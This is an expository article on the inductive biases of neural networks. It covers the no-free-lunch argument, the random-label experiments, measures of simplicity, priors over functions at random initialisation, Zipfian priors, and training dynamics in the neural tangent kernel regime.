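# Inductive biases in neural network training: which functions networks learn, and why

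## Why a network needs a preference among functions

The inductive bias of a learner is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. Neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots, rely heavily on such a preference because a large network could fit its training data with a vast number of functions, most of which would be useless on new data. Designers mostly don't specify the preference explicitly. It comes from the network's design, its random starting weights, the training procedure and whatever the network learned earlier. Much research of the past decade has tried to determine how much each contributes.

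### Networks, weights and training

A network takes a list of numbers $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With one layer of $H$ such units between input and output, the whole network is

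$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together. The architecture is the part that stays fixed: how many units there are and what connects to what. Each setting of $\theta$ gives one function, so an architecture is a map from weights to functions. Many settings give the same function. Doubling $w_j$ and $b_j$ while halving $v_j$, for example, changes the weights and leaves every output as it was.

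Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve whose width is the initialisation scale. The training loss measures how badly the network does on its $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for the distance between the output and the correct label $y_i$. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time.

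A network interpolates its training data when it fits the data exactly or almost exactly. It may still fail to generalise, meaning that its error is high on new examples from the same source. Researchers estimate this error with a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between test error and training error.

### What the data leave open

A yes/no function of three binary variables, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, has 8 possible inputs, so there are $2^8=256$ such functions. Suppose a learner is trained on five of these inputs, with output 0 for 000, 001 and 010, and output 1 for 100 and 101. Each of the other three inputs could have either output, so $2^3=8$ functions still fit the data.

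| Output on 011 | Output on 110 | Output on 111 | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_1$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $x_1$, unless $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $x_1$, unless $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$ together |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_3$ if $x_2=1$, otherwise $x_1$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $x_1$, flipped when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1 |
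| 1 | 0 | 0 | $x_1$ if $x_2=0$, otherwise $x_3$ and not $x_1$ |

The data give no reason to pick the top row, though most people would. On every unseen input, four of the eight functions output 0 and four output 1, so a learner has to choose among them on some basis other than fit. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and DesJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*).

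A Boolean function of seven inputs has 128 possible input cases. After training on 64 of them, $2^{64}$ functions still fit, or about $2\times10^{19}$. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) used this setting to compare trained networks with a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit. The random learner did no better than chance on the other 64 cases.

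The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the point. In the best-known version, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen cases, 50%, when averaged over all possible yes/no labellings, so gains on some labellings are offset by losses on others. Restricting the learner to a small set of candidate functions does not avoid the problem, because the set must still be chosen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose a function returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. The line $f(x)=x$ and the cubic $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ both fit, but at zero the line gives 0 and the cubic gives 9. The line belongs to a family of 361 functions of the form $a_1x+a_0$, and the cubic belongs to an equally small family of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Rejecting the second family as contrived is itself an inductive bias. Past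 experience cannot justify this bias from scratch, since the same counting applies to a learner that tries to predict its next problem from its earlier ones.

Learning works in practice because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible labellings. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out that nearly all labellings are patternless, since at most about one string of bits in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The same researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections to well below the size of a plain list, which would be almost impossible for random labels. A learner that prefers functions with short descriptions can therefore do well on many real tasks without violating the no free lunch theorem. However, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) presents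 real tasks on which networks' usual preference is not the best one, and traces that preference largely to the choice of activation function, the non-linear function inside each unit.

### The random-label experiment

An older explanation of generalisation relied on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a function class can fit arbitrary labels, and did not need a preference among individual functions. If the class has low capacity and there is enough data, training error is close to test error for every function in it, so low training error is good evidence of low test error. Large networks had high capacity in principle, but perhaps SGD only ever reached a small part of what they could represent, in which case the explanation would still hold.

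In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the original labels. The new labels had no relation to the images, so if SGD could reach only a limited set of functions, training should have stalled.

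A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, where guessing gives 10%. The same network also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, and its test accuracy was 85.75% without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (random alterations of the images). Adding both raised test accuracy to 89.05%. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks even fitted labels to images made of pure noise.

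Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct examples with $d$ input numbers each. They project the examples onto a line so that no two land on the same point, and sort them. They then give the network $n$ ReLU units, with thresholds placed so that example $k$ activates only the first $k$ units. Finally, they set the output weights in order, using the $k$th weight to fit example $k$, which leaves the outputs for earlier examples unchanged. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this construction uses 103,072 weights, a small fraction of the number in Inception.

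The network, optimiser and settings were the same in both runs, but the generalisation gap rose from about 14 percentage points with true labels to about 90 with random labels. Any bound on the gap that depends only on those three things must therefore allow for 90 points, which is too loose to explain the much smaller gap with true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the experiment also rules out the fallback explanation that SGD can't reach functions that fit noise, because it did reach them. The explanation has to involve which interpolating function training selects and how well that choice suits the data.

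How deep the puzzle goes is in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that older and simpler models show the same behaviour, including high-order polynomials with a stronger penalty on the higher powers. He distinguishes a hard restriction, which removes functions from the class, from a soft preference, which keeps them all and ranks them. A long-established bound already covers the soft kind. If one assigns each function $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

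$$\text{true error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If $P(h)$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe $h$, then with 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, a function that fits them all and has a 10,000-bit description has a true error of at most about 26%. A function that memorises 50,000 random labels from ten classes typically needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, so its bound exceeds 100%. The bound therefore separates the two cases, which capacity could not do.

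Sterkenburg and colleagues accept bounds of this kind but deny that they settle the matter. The bound is tight only if the data happen to have a short description in the language chosen beforehand. That is an assumption about the world, and calling it "simplicity" does not justify it. The objection seems right, but it leaves open the practical question of which functions networks favour, and experiments can answer that.

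### What a network can represent, find, and find first

Questions about inductive bias are easy to run together, and the random-label experiment bears on only some of them.

The architecture alone determines which functions a network can represent. The $2n+d$ construction is a result about representation, and its proof does not involve training.

An architecture may be able to express a function that gradient descent cannot in practice find. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) studied this problem in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers find it notoriously hard to learn parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long inputs a transformer can fit functions like parity only at sharp minima, where a tiny change to the weights ruins the fit. The proof does not rest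 on any limit to what transformers can express. There is also a practical limit to how much a network can memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models trained on random sequences stored an amount of information that grew roughly in line with their number of weights.

Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, repeated the comparison of real data with noise and examined their networks during training as well as at the end. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual ones. Two networks that both reach zero training error can pass through quite different functions on the way, which matters a great deal to anyone who stops training early. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) therefore distinguishes simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions, from spectral bias, the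 tendency to fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones.

### Five meanings of "simple"

Nearly every account of what networks favour uses the word "simple", but not always with the same meaning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) refers to "several inequivalent notions". Five of them matter most here.

- Short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so Mingard and colleagues write out the function's outputs as a string and measure how well a Lempel-Ziv method, the kind used in file compression, shortens it.
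- Low frequency. A function is simple if it varies slowly as the input changes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) splits images into coarse and fine detail and measures what share of a network's sensitivity belongs to the coarse part.
- Low sensitivity. Flip one input at a time and count how many of the flips change the output, averaged over all inputs. For long inputs, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, estimate the average from a sample.
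- Few effective units. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, count how many hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads a network would need to compute the same function.
- Small norm. Add up the squares of all the weights. Since many weight settings give the same function, the figure for a function is the smallest total that produces it.

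The measures can disagree even on the eight functions in the table. The rule "$x_1$" has an average sensitivity of 1, since flipping $x_1$ always changes the output and flipping the others never does. The rule "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" also has an average sensitivity of 1, so only a preference for short descriptions would favor "$x_1$" over it. The measures disagree most sharply on parity, which a one-line program can compute but which is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any input always changes the output. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that average sensitivity does not fully explain why the outputs of real language models depend on only a few of their inputs. It proposes disturbing all the inputs at once and measuring how much the output changes.

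Some of the measures are related. For functions of binary inputs, average sensitivity is a weighted sum of the function's frequencies, with more weight on higher ones, so Hahn and Rofin treat low sensitivity as a counterpart of low frequency. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved a link between norm and description length for fixed-precision looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. If the shortest program for a function has $K$ bits, the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it, suitably scaled, approaches $K/\log_2 K$ as $K$ grows. This result applies to the weights with the smallest norm, and gradient descent may well settle on others.

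## The preference for simple functions before training

A network with random weights already computes some function, and some functions turn up far more often than others. Researchers can measure this preference without training anything. They draw the weights at random, record the network's output on every input, and repeat. The share of draws that give a function $f$ estimates its prior probability,

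$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\big[f_\theta=f\big],$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of the starting weights. These probabilities together make up the prior over functions. It depends on the architecture and the initialisation scale, but not on the labels or the optimiser.

### A prior small enough to work out by hand

The smallest useful example is a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The input 00 always gives 0. Both weights are positive a quarter of the time, and then the other three inputs all give 1. Both are negative another quarter of the time, and then every input gives 0. When the signs differ, the output on 11 depends on which weight has the larger absolute value.

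| Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | $x_1$ | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | $x_2$ | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1/8 |

There are 16 yes/no functions of two inputs, so a uniform distribution would give each a probability of 1/16. The perceptron can't compute ten of them, so those ten have probability zero.

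Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). For a perceptron of this kind with $n$ inputs, the number of input cases that give 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2^n-1$. With seven inputs, each count has probability 1/128. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so that function has probability 1/128, while all the functions that output 1 on exactly 64 cases have a combined probability of 1/128. On average, the prior therefore gives higher probability to individual functions whose outputs are nearly all the same.

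The prior also determines how often each function is found by a very crude learner, which redraws its weights at random until the network fits the training data. If $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set $S$, the probability that this learner ends up with a particular fitting function $f$ is $P(f)/P(S)$. If the perceptron's only training example is that 10 gives 1, three functions fit, and the learner ends up with "$x_1$ or $x_2$" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), such a learner may need only a few draws if the target function is simple, because simple functions take up so much of the prior. Real networks learn by gradient descent, and a later section discusses how closely the two procedures agree.

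### From short descriptions to high probability

An argument about random computer programs suggests why random weights might favour simple functions. If a computer runs random bits as a program, each program of $L$ bits has probability $2^{-L}$. Outputs with a short program should therefore be much more common than those that need a long one. Leonid Levin proved this in 1974, and the result is now called the coding theorem (*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) gives the history). It states that the probability of an output $x$ lies between $2^{-K(x)}$ and $2^{-K(x)+d}$, where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ (the length of its shortest program) and $d$ is a constant that depends only on the computer.

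A network with random weights also turns random numbers into an output, namely a function, but it isn't a general-purpose computer. For many maps of this sort, researchers have found a weaker relation:

$$P(f)\;\lesssim\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. The map has to be simple, since otherwise patterns in the outputs could come from the map and not from the random numbers. The relation is only an upper bound, so complex functions cannot have high probability, but a simple function can still be very improbable. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats many such cases as a signature of simplicity bias. Random draws nevertheless tend to produce outputs whose probabilities are close to the bound, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic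 probability prior* (2022) points out.

The usual stand-in, Lempel-Ziv complexity, counts the pieces produced by cutting the string of a function's outputs from left to right, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler function. Each piece copies earlier material for as long as possible and then adds one more symbol. With three inputs, the function "$x_1$" gives 00001111, which splits into 0, 0001 and 111. Parity gives 01101001, which splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1. Parity scores 5 against 3 even though a short program can compute it, because the method detects repetition and can miss other kinds of regularity.

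### Ordered and chaotic networks

Even if random networks favour simple functions, some other property of these networks might explain why trained networks generalise. One way to test this is to weaken the preference without changing the architecture. This is hard with ReLU networks because their prior barely changes with the initialisation scale $\sigma_w$. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies its output by a positive number, so every yes/no answer stays the same.

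The tanh function, a smooth curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, behaves differently. When $\sigma_w$ is small, the network is in the ordered regime, where two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When $\sigma_w$ is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get almost unrelated outputs. The preference for simple functions is weaker in the chaotic regime.

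Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this transition to vary the strength of the preference for simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, preprint 2023). Their tanh networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew $10^8$ random sets of weights at each weight scale, from $\sigma_w=1$ to $\sigma_w=8$. At $\sigma_w=1$, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At $\sigma_w=8$, a function's probability fell more slowly with its Lempel-Ziv complexity, but they estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

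They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input cases, with 1,000 random starts for each target function, and stopped each run when it first reached zero training error. On simple targets, the $\sigma_w=8$ networks made many more errors on the other 64 cases than the $\sigma_w=1$ networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. The function learned most often at $\sigma_w=1$ was usually simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks usually learned a more complex one. Both could represent the same functions and fitted the training data, so differences in capacity can't explain the gap in errors.

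Raising $\sigma_w$ also changes how gradients pass through the layers, so the optimiser could be causing the effect. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting much of the result without gradient descent. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by the level's total prior probability. They tried targets with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. The predictions captured the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks at both scales, which makes the prior the more likely cause, at least in this small system.

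### Why a somewhat weaker preference can fail

It may seem odd that a network can favour its simplest functions by a factor of $10^{25}$ and still generalise badly. The explanation is that complex functions are so numerous. Roughly $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is proportional to

$$2^K\times 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}.$$

With $a=1$ the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. With $a=0.8$ the total is proportional to $2^{20}$ at $K=100$ and to $2^{10}$ at $K=50$, so the more complex level gets $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much. A single function at $K=50$ is still $2^{40}$ times as likely as one at $K=100$, but there are $2^{50}$ times as many functions at $K=100$.

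This matches what Mingard and colleagues measured. At $\sigma_w=1$ the total probability was nearly the same across levels of complexity, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks were exponentially more likely to produce complex functions. They also ran a test in which they discarded any solution above a complexity ceiling. As the ceiling rose past the complexity of the target, error rose steadily for a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit, but hardly changed for the $\sigma_w=1$ networks. Being able to represent complex functions does little harm if the prior gives them little weight. Mingard and colleagues remarked in the preprint that even a weakened preference "might still qualify as Occam's razor", so the strength of the preference matters as well as its existence.

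### The Zipfian prior

One can describe the same balance without measuring complexity at all. Rank the functions from most to least probable. If about $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$ and each has probability of about $2^{-K}$, then a function of complexity $K$ has a rank of about $2^K$, and its probability is proportional to one over its rank. This is Zipf's law, which is best known from word frequencies. For seven binary inputs the formula is

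$$P(f)=\frac{1}{128\ln 2\times\text{rank}(f)},$$

which gives the top function a probability of about 1.1%.

In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) looked for this pattern in larger systems. He took 20 or 100 inputs from a dataset and counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave those inputs the same yes/no labels. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and graph networks all came close to Zipf's law, except for the few most probable functions. With 20 inputs there are only about a million functions, so $10^8$ draws show nearly the whole curve of probability against rank. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ functions, and the evidence for the unseen part of the curve is indirect. Because probabilities must add up to one, Zipf's law fixes the curve's height as well as its slope, and the observed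 height matched this prediction. If probability had fallen as $\text{rank}^{-1.1}$, the predicted height would have been seven times greater.

The thesis also has a theorem about priors proportional to $\text{rank}^{-\alpha}$. Suppose a learner trains on a fraction $q$ of all inputs and picks among the fitting functions in proportion to the prior. Suppose also that the prior is as helpful as it could be and ranks functions exactly by how similar they are to the target. For $\alpha<1$, the error $\epsilon$ on the remaining inputs still can't fall below the solution of

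$$\ln\!\Big(\frac1\epsilon-1\Big)=\alpha\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{(1-q)\,\epsilon}-1\Big)$$

when the number of inputs is very large. The table solves this for $q=1/2$. It also applies the earlier counting argument, in which $\alpha$ plays the part of $a$.

| Exponent | Total prior at $K=100$, relative to $K=50$ | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 1,024 | 5% |
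| 0.5 | about 34 million | 29% |
| 0 | about $10^{15}$ | 50% |

Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues, in *Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, conclude that a network with more parameters than data can learn successfully only if its prior is Zipf-like. The table suggests a weaker conclusion, since an exponent of 0.9 rules out perfect generalisation but sets an error floor of only 0.2%, which few people would mind. Real priors don't rank functions perfectly, so their errors should be higher. When Mingard trained ten-layer tanh networks on handwritten digits, test accuracy dropped significantly as a larger $\sigma_w$ lowered the exponent. Exponents above 1 cause a different problem, because they make many target functions unlearnable for a learner that tolerates some training errors.

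A Zipfian prior isn't enough for good learning either. Mingard gives the example of a very deep network whose prior is Zipfian but retains no information about which inputs resemble each other. Learning also depends on which functions have the highest probability. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks have nearly the same curve of probability against rank, but they give the highest probabilities to different functions, and Mingard attributes their differences in performance to this ordering.

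### Evidence beyond small Boolean functions

The preference has been proved only for simplified cases. Besides the perceptron, these include a network with discrete weights, studied in Mingard's thesis. Each such network corresponds to a logical formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or", and a function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental, and the cleanest experiments use seven binary inputs.

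Mingard and colleagues repeated part of their study on images, training fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Raising $\sigma_w$ or adding layers made generalisation worse, as the theory predicts. In the digit experiments, the networks with the weaker preference for simple functions also produced more complex functions before training. For images, they used a different complexity measure, the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries lie among the examples. The systems were too large for them to carry out the full prediction, so the image results are consistent with the Boolean ones but test less of the theory.

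The measure of simplicity is also a weak point, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with measures other than Lempel-Ziv. The link to the coding theorem is harder to defend. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, which becomes negligible for very long strings. For any given string, however, the choice of language can make the complexity almost anything, as Sterkenburg (2026) emphasises in *Solomonoff induction*. A function of seven inputs can be written as a string of only 128 bits, and a shift of 30 bits would change its predicted probability by a factor of about a billion. The coding theorem therefore makes the observed preference plausible but can't predict it, so the evidence for the preference has to come from measurements.

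For looped transformers, Musat linked the smallest weight norm to description length. He also asked whether random weights in these networks would favour short programs, and found a further obstacle. Suppose the weights are drawn independently and the network grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat calls these results partial and leaves open whether the growing case could still produce a sensible prior. They show that a result about the best weights for a function doesn't automatically apply to typical random weights.

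### How the activation function sets the preference

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target function is simple. When Mingard and colleagues made the target more complex by replacing 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, the networks with the stronger preference lost much of their advantage. The contrast between tanh and ReLU suggests that choosing the activation function is one way to adjust the preference to the task.

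*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* tests this idea by having an algorithm design the activation function, a curve made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. In each round, an inner loop trains a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to reduce error on held-out examples. Every round starts from new random weights so that the curve can't adapt to one particular set. The paper measures complexity by total variation, which adds up the rises and falls in the output along a straight line between two training examples.

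For image classification, the search found little to improve. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at something very close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the networks instead had to output the class as a quantity, such as the number 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned curves gave clearly better accuracy on the same images, and the trained networks had higher total variation. Standard networks usually lose to decision trees on the kind of data found in spreadsheets, but the learned curves closed the gap on 16 such datasets. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Even so, some of these datasets did best with low complexity.

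These experiments don't isolate the prior, because changing the activation function affects the course of training as well as the starting distribution. Complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since networks with equal total variation but different activation functions reached different accuracies on a set of house-number photographs.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* applies a similar method to transformers to test whether one set of preferences can suit every task. It learns curves to replace two standard components, the GeLU and the softmax that sets how much attention each position gets, then freezes the curves and trains new models from scratch. On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the new models learned two to three times as fast as a well-tuned standard transformer. The benefit rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks unless the tasks were closely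 related, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the specialised models did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better.

This could mean that a design has to give up generality to become good at arithmetic. The evidence doesn't settle this, because each search used a single, narrow task and didn't reward performance on the others. Optimising the curves on several tasks at once would be a fairer test, which the paper leaves for future work.

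## Training near the starting weights: the kernel regime

The prior over functions describes a network that has seen no data. Training adds further biases, which are easiest to work out when the weights barely move. In this case, called the kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so we can calculate which parts of the target it learns first and which function it ends up with.

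### A linear stand-in for the network

If training moves the weights only a short way from their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is approximately

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with one weight. These entries act as fixed features, and training only adjusts their coefficients. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of $x$.

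Take the squared loss $\ell=\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and write $e_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ for the error on example $i$. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i e_i\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x_i)$. The output on any input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Theta(x,x_i)\,e_i,\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

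The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a correction on one input also shifts the output on another. If $K$ is the matrix with entries $\Theta(x_i,x_j)/n$, each step multiplies the list of errors $e$ by $I-\eta K$, and the weights no longer appear in the update formula.

The approximation works best in wide networks, where so many weights contribute to each output that tiny changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the function. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity, $\Theta$ stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly real networks approach this limit. They trained ReLU networks with three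 hidden layers of $m$ units on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank as $1/\sqrt m$ in the first and last layers and as $1/m$ in the middle layers.

### A separate speed for each pattern

The eigenvectors of $K$ are patterns of error across the training examples that $K$ rescales without altering their shape, so $Ku_k=\lambda_k u_k$. Each step multiplies the error along $u_k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$. When the steps are small, the size of this error after $t$ steps is

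$$c_k(t)=c_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t},$$

and it halves every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps. With $\eta=1$, an error with eigenvalue 1 halves at $t=0.69$ and an error with eigenvalue 0.01 halves at $t=69$. These times treat training as continuous. A single real step with $\eta=1$ would remove the first error completely and leave 99% of the second.

Two very similar training inputs are enough to produce these eigenvalues. Suppose $\Theta$ is 1.01 between each input and itself and 0.99 between the two. Then

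$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.505&0.495\\0.495&0.505\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern $(1,1)$, in which both outputs are wrong in the same direction, has eigenvalue 1, and the pattern $(1,-1)$, in which they are wrong in opposite directions, has eigenvalue 0.01. In this example, the network starts with output 0 on both inputs, and the labels are 1 and 0.

| Time | Shared error left | Opposite error left | Output on first input | Output on second input |
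|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 69 | 0% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

By $t=5$ the network has learned the average of the two labels but almost nothing about the difference between them.

The gaps between eigenvalues can be even larger on real data. Jacot and colleagues took 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000, and found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. With $\eta=1$, the errors along the corresponding patterns would halve after about 15, 640 and 890 steps. The first pattern was almost constant across the digits. They then chose a target that differed from the starting function only by the second pattern. An infinitely wide network should move straight towards such a target. Wider networks strayed less from the straight path when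 they compared widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

### Early stopping as a filter

A network whose outputs start near zero has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$ of pattern $k$ by time $t$. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the patterns with eigenvalues well above $1/(\eta t)$ and little of those with eigenvalues well below it. Whether this helps depends on which patterns contain the noise. If the true value in the example is 0.5 on both inputs, and the labels 1 and 0 are noisy measurements of it, stopping at $t=5$ gives nearly the right answer. If the labels are correct, a network stopped at that time has learned little of the difference between them.

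*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) studies a ReLU network with one input and fixed unit thresholds, which make the model exactly linear in its trainable weights. After $n$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, the network has learned frequencies up to about $(\varepsilon n)^{1/4}$, so learning detail twice as fine takes 16 times as many steps.

Unevenly spread data make it harder to choose a stopping time. Basri, Galun and colleagues showed in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) that a network learns more slowly where examples are sparse. They trained a network on the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave, with many examples in one half of the input range and few in the other. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave in the sparse half. By then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half.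 If the fast wave were noise, stopping early enough to avoid fitting it in the dense half would be too early to fit the slow wave in the sparse half.

### Estimating the hidden penalty

Early stopping has the same effect as a penalty on the weights. For a linear model that starts from zero, stopping at time $t$ gives the same weights as training to convergence with an added penalty of $\tfrac12p_k$ times the squared weight in each eigenvector direction, where

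$$p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{-t}-1}\approx\frac{\lambda_k}{e^{\eta\lambda_k t}-1}.$$

With such a penalty, the model learns a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+p_k)$ of each pattern, which equals the same $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$. At $t=5$ in the example, the penalty is about 0.007 for the pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 0.195 for the one with eigenvalue 0.01.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to recover hidden penalties from trained models. If training stops early, the gradient of the loss $L$ is not yet zero. They assume that a hidden penalty $R$ balances it, so that $\nabla R=-\nabla L$. They then choose a formula for $R$ with adjustable strengths and find the strengths that make $\nabla R$ match $-\nabla L$ most closely, with one equation for each weight.

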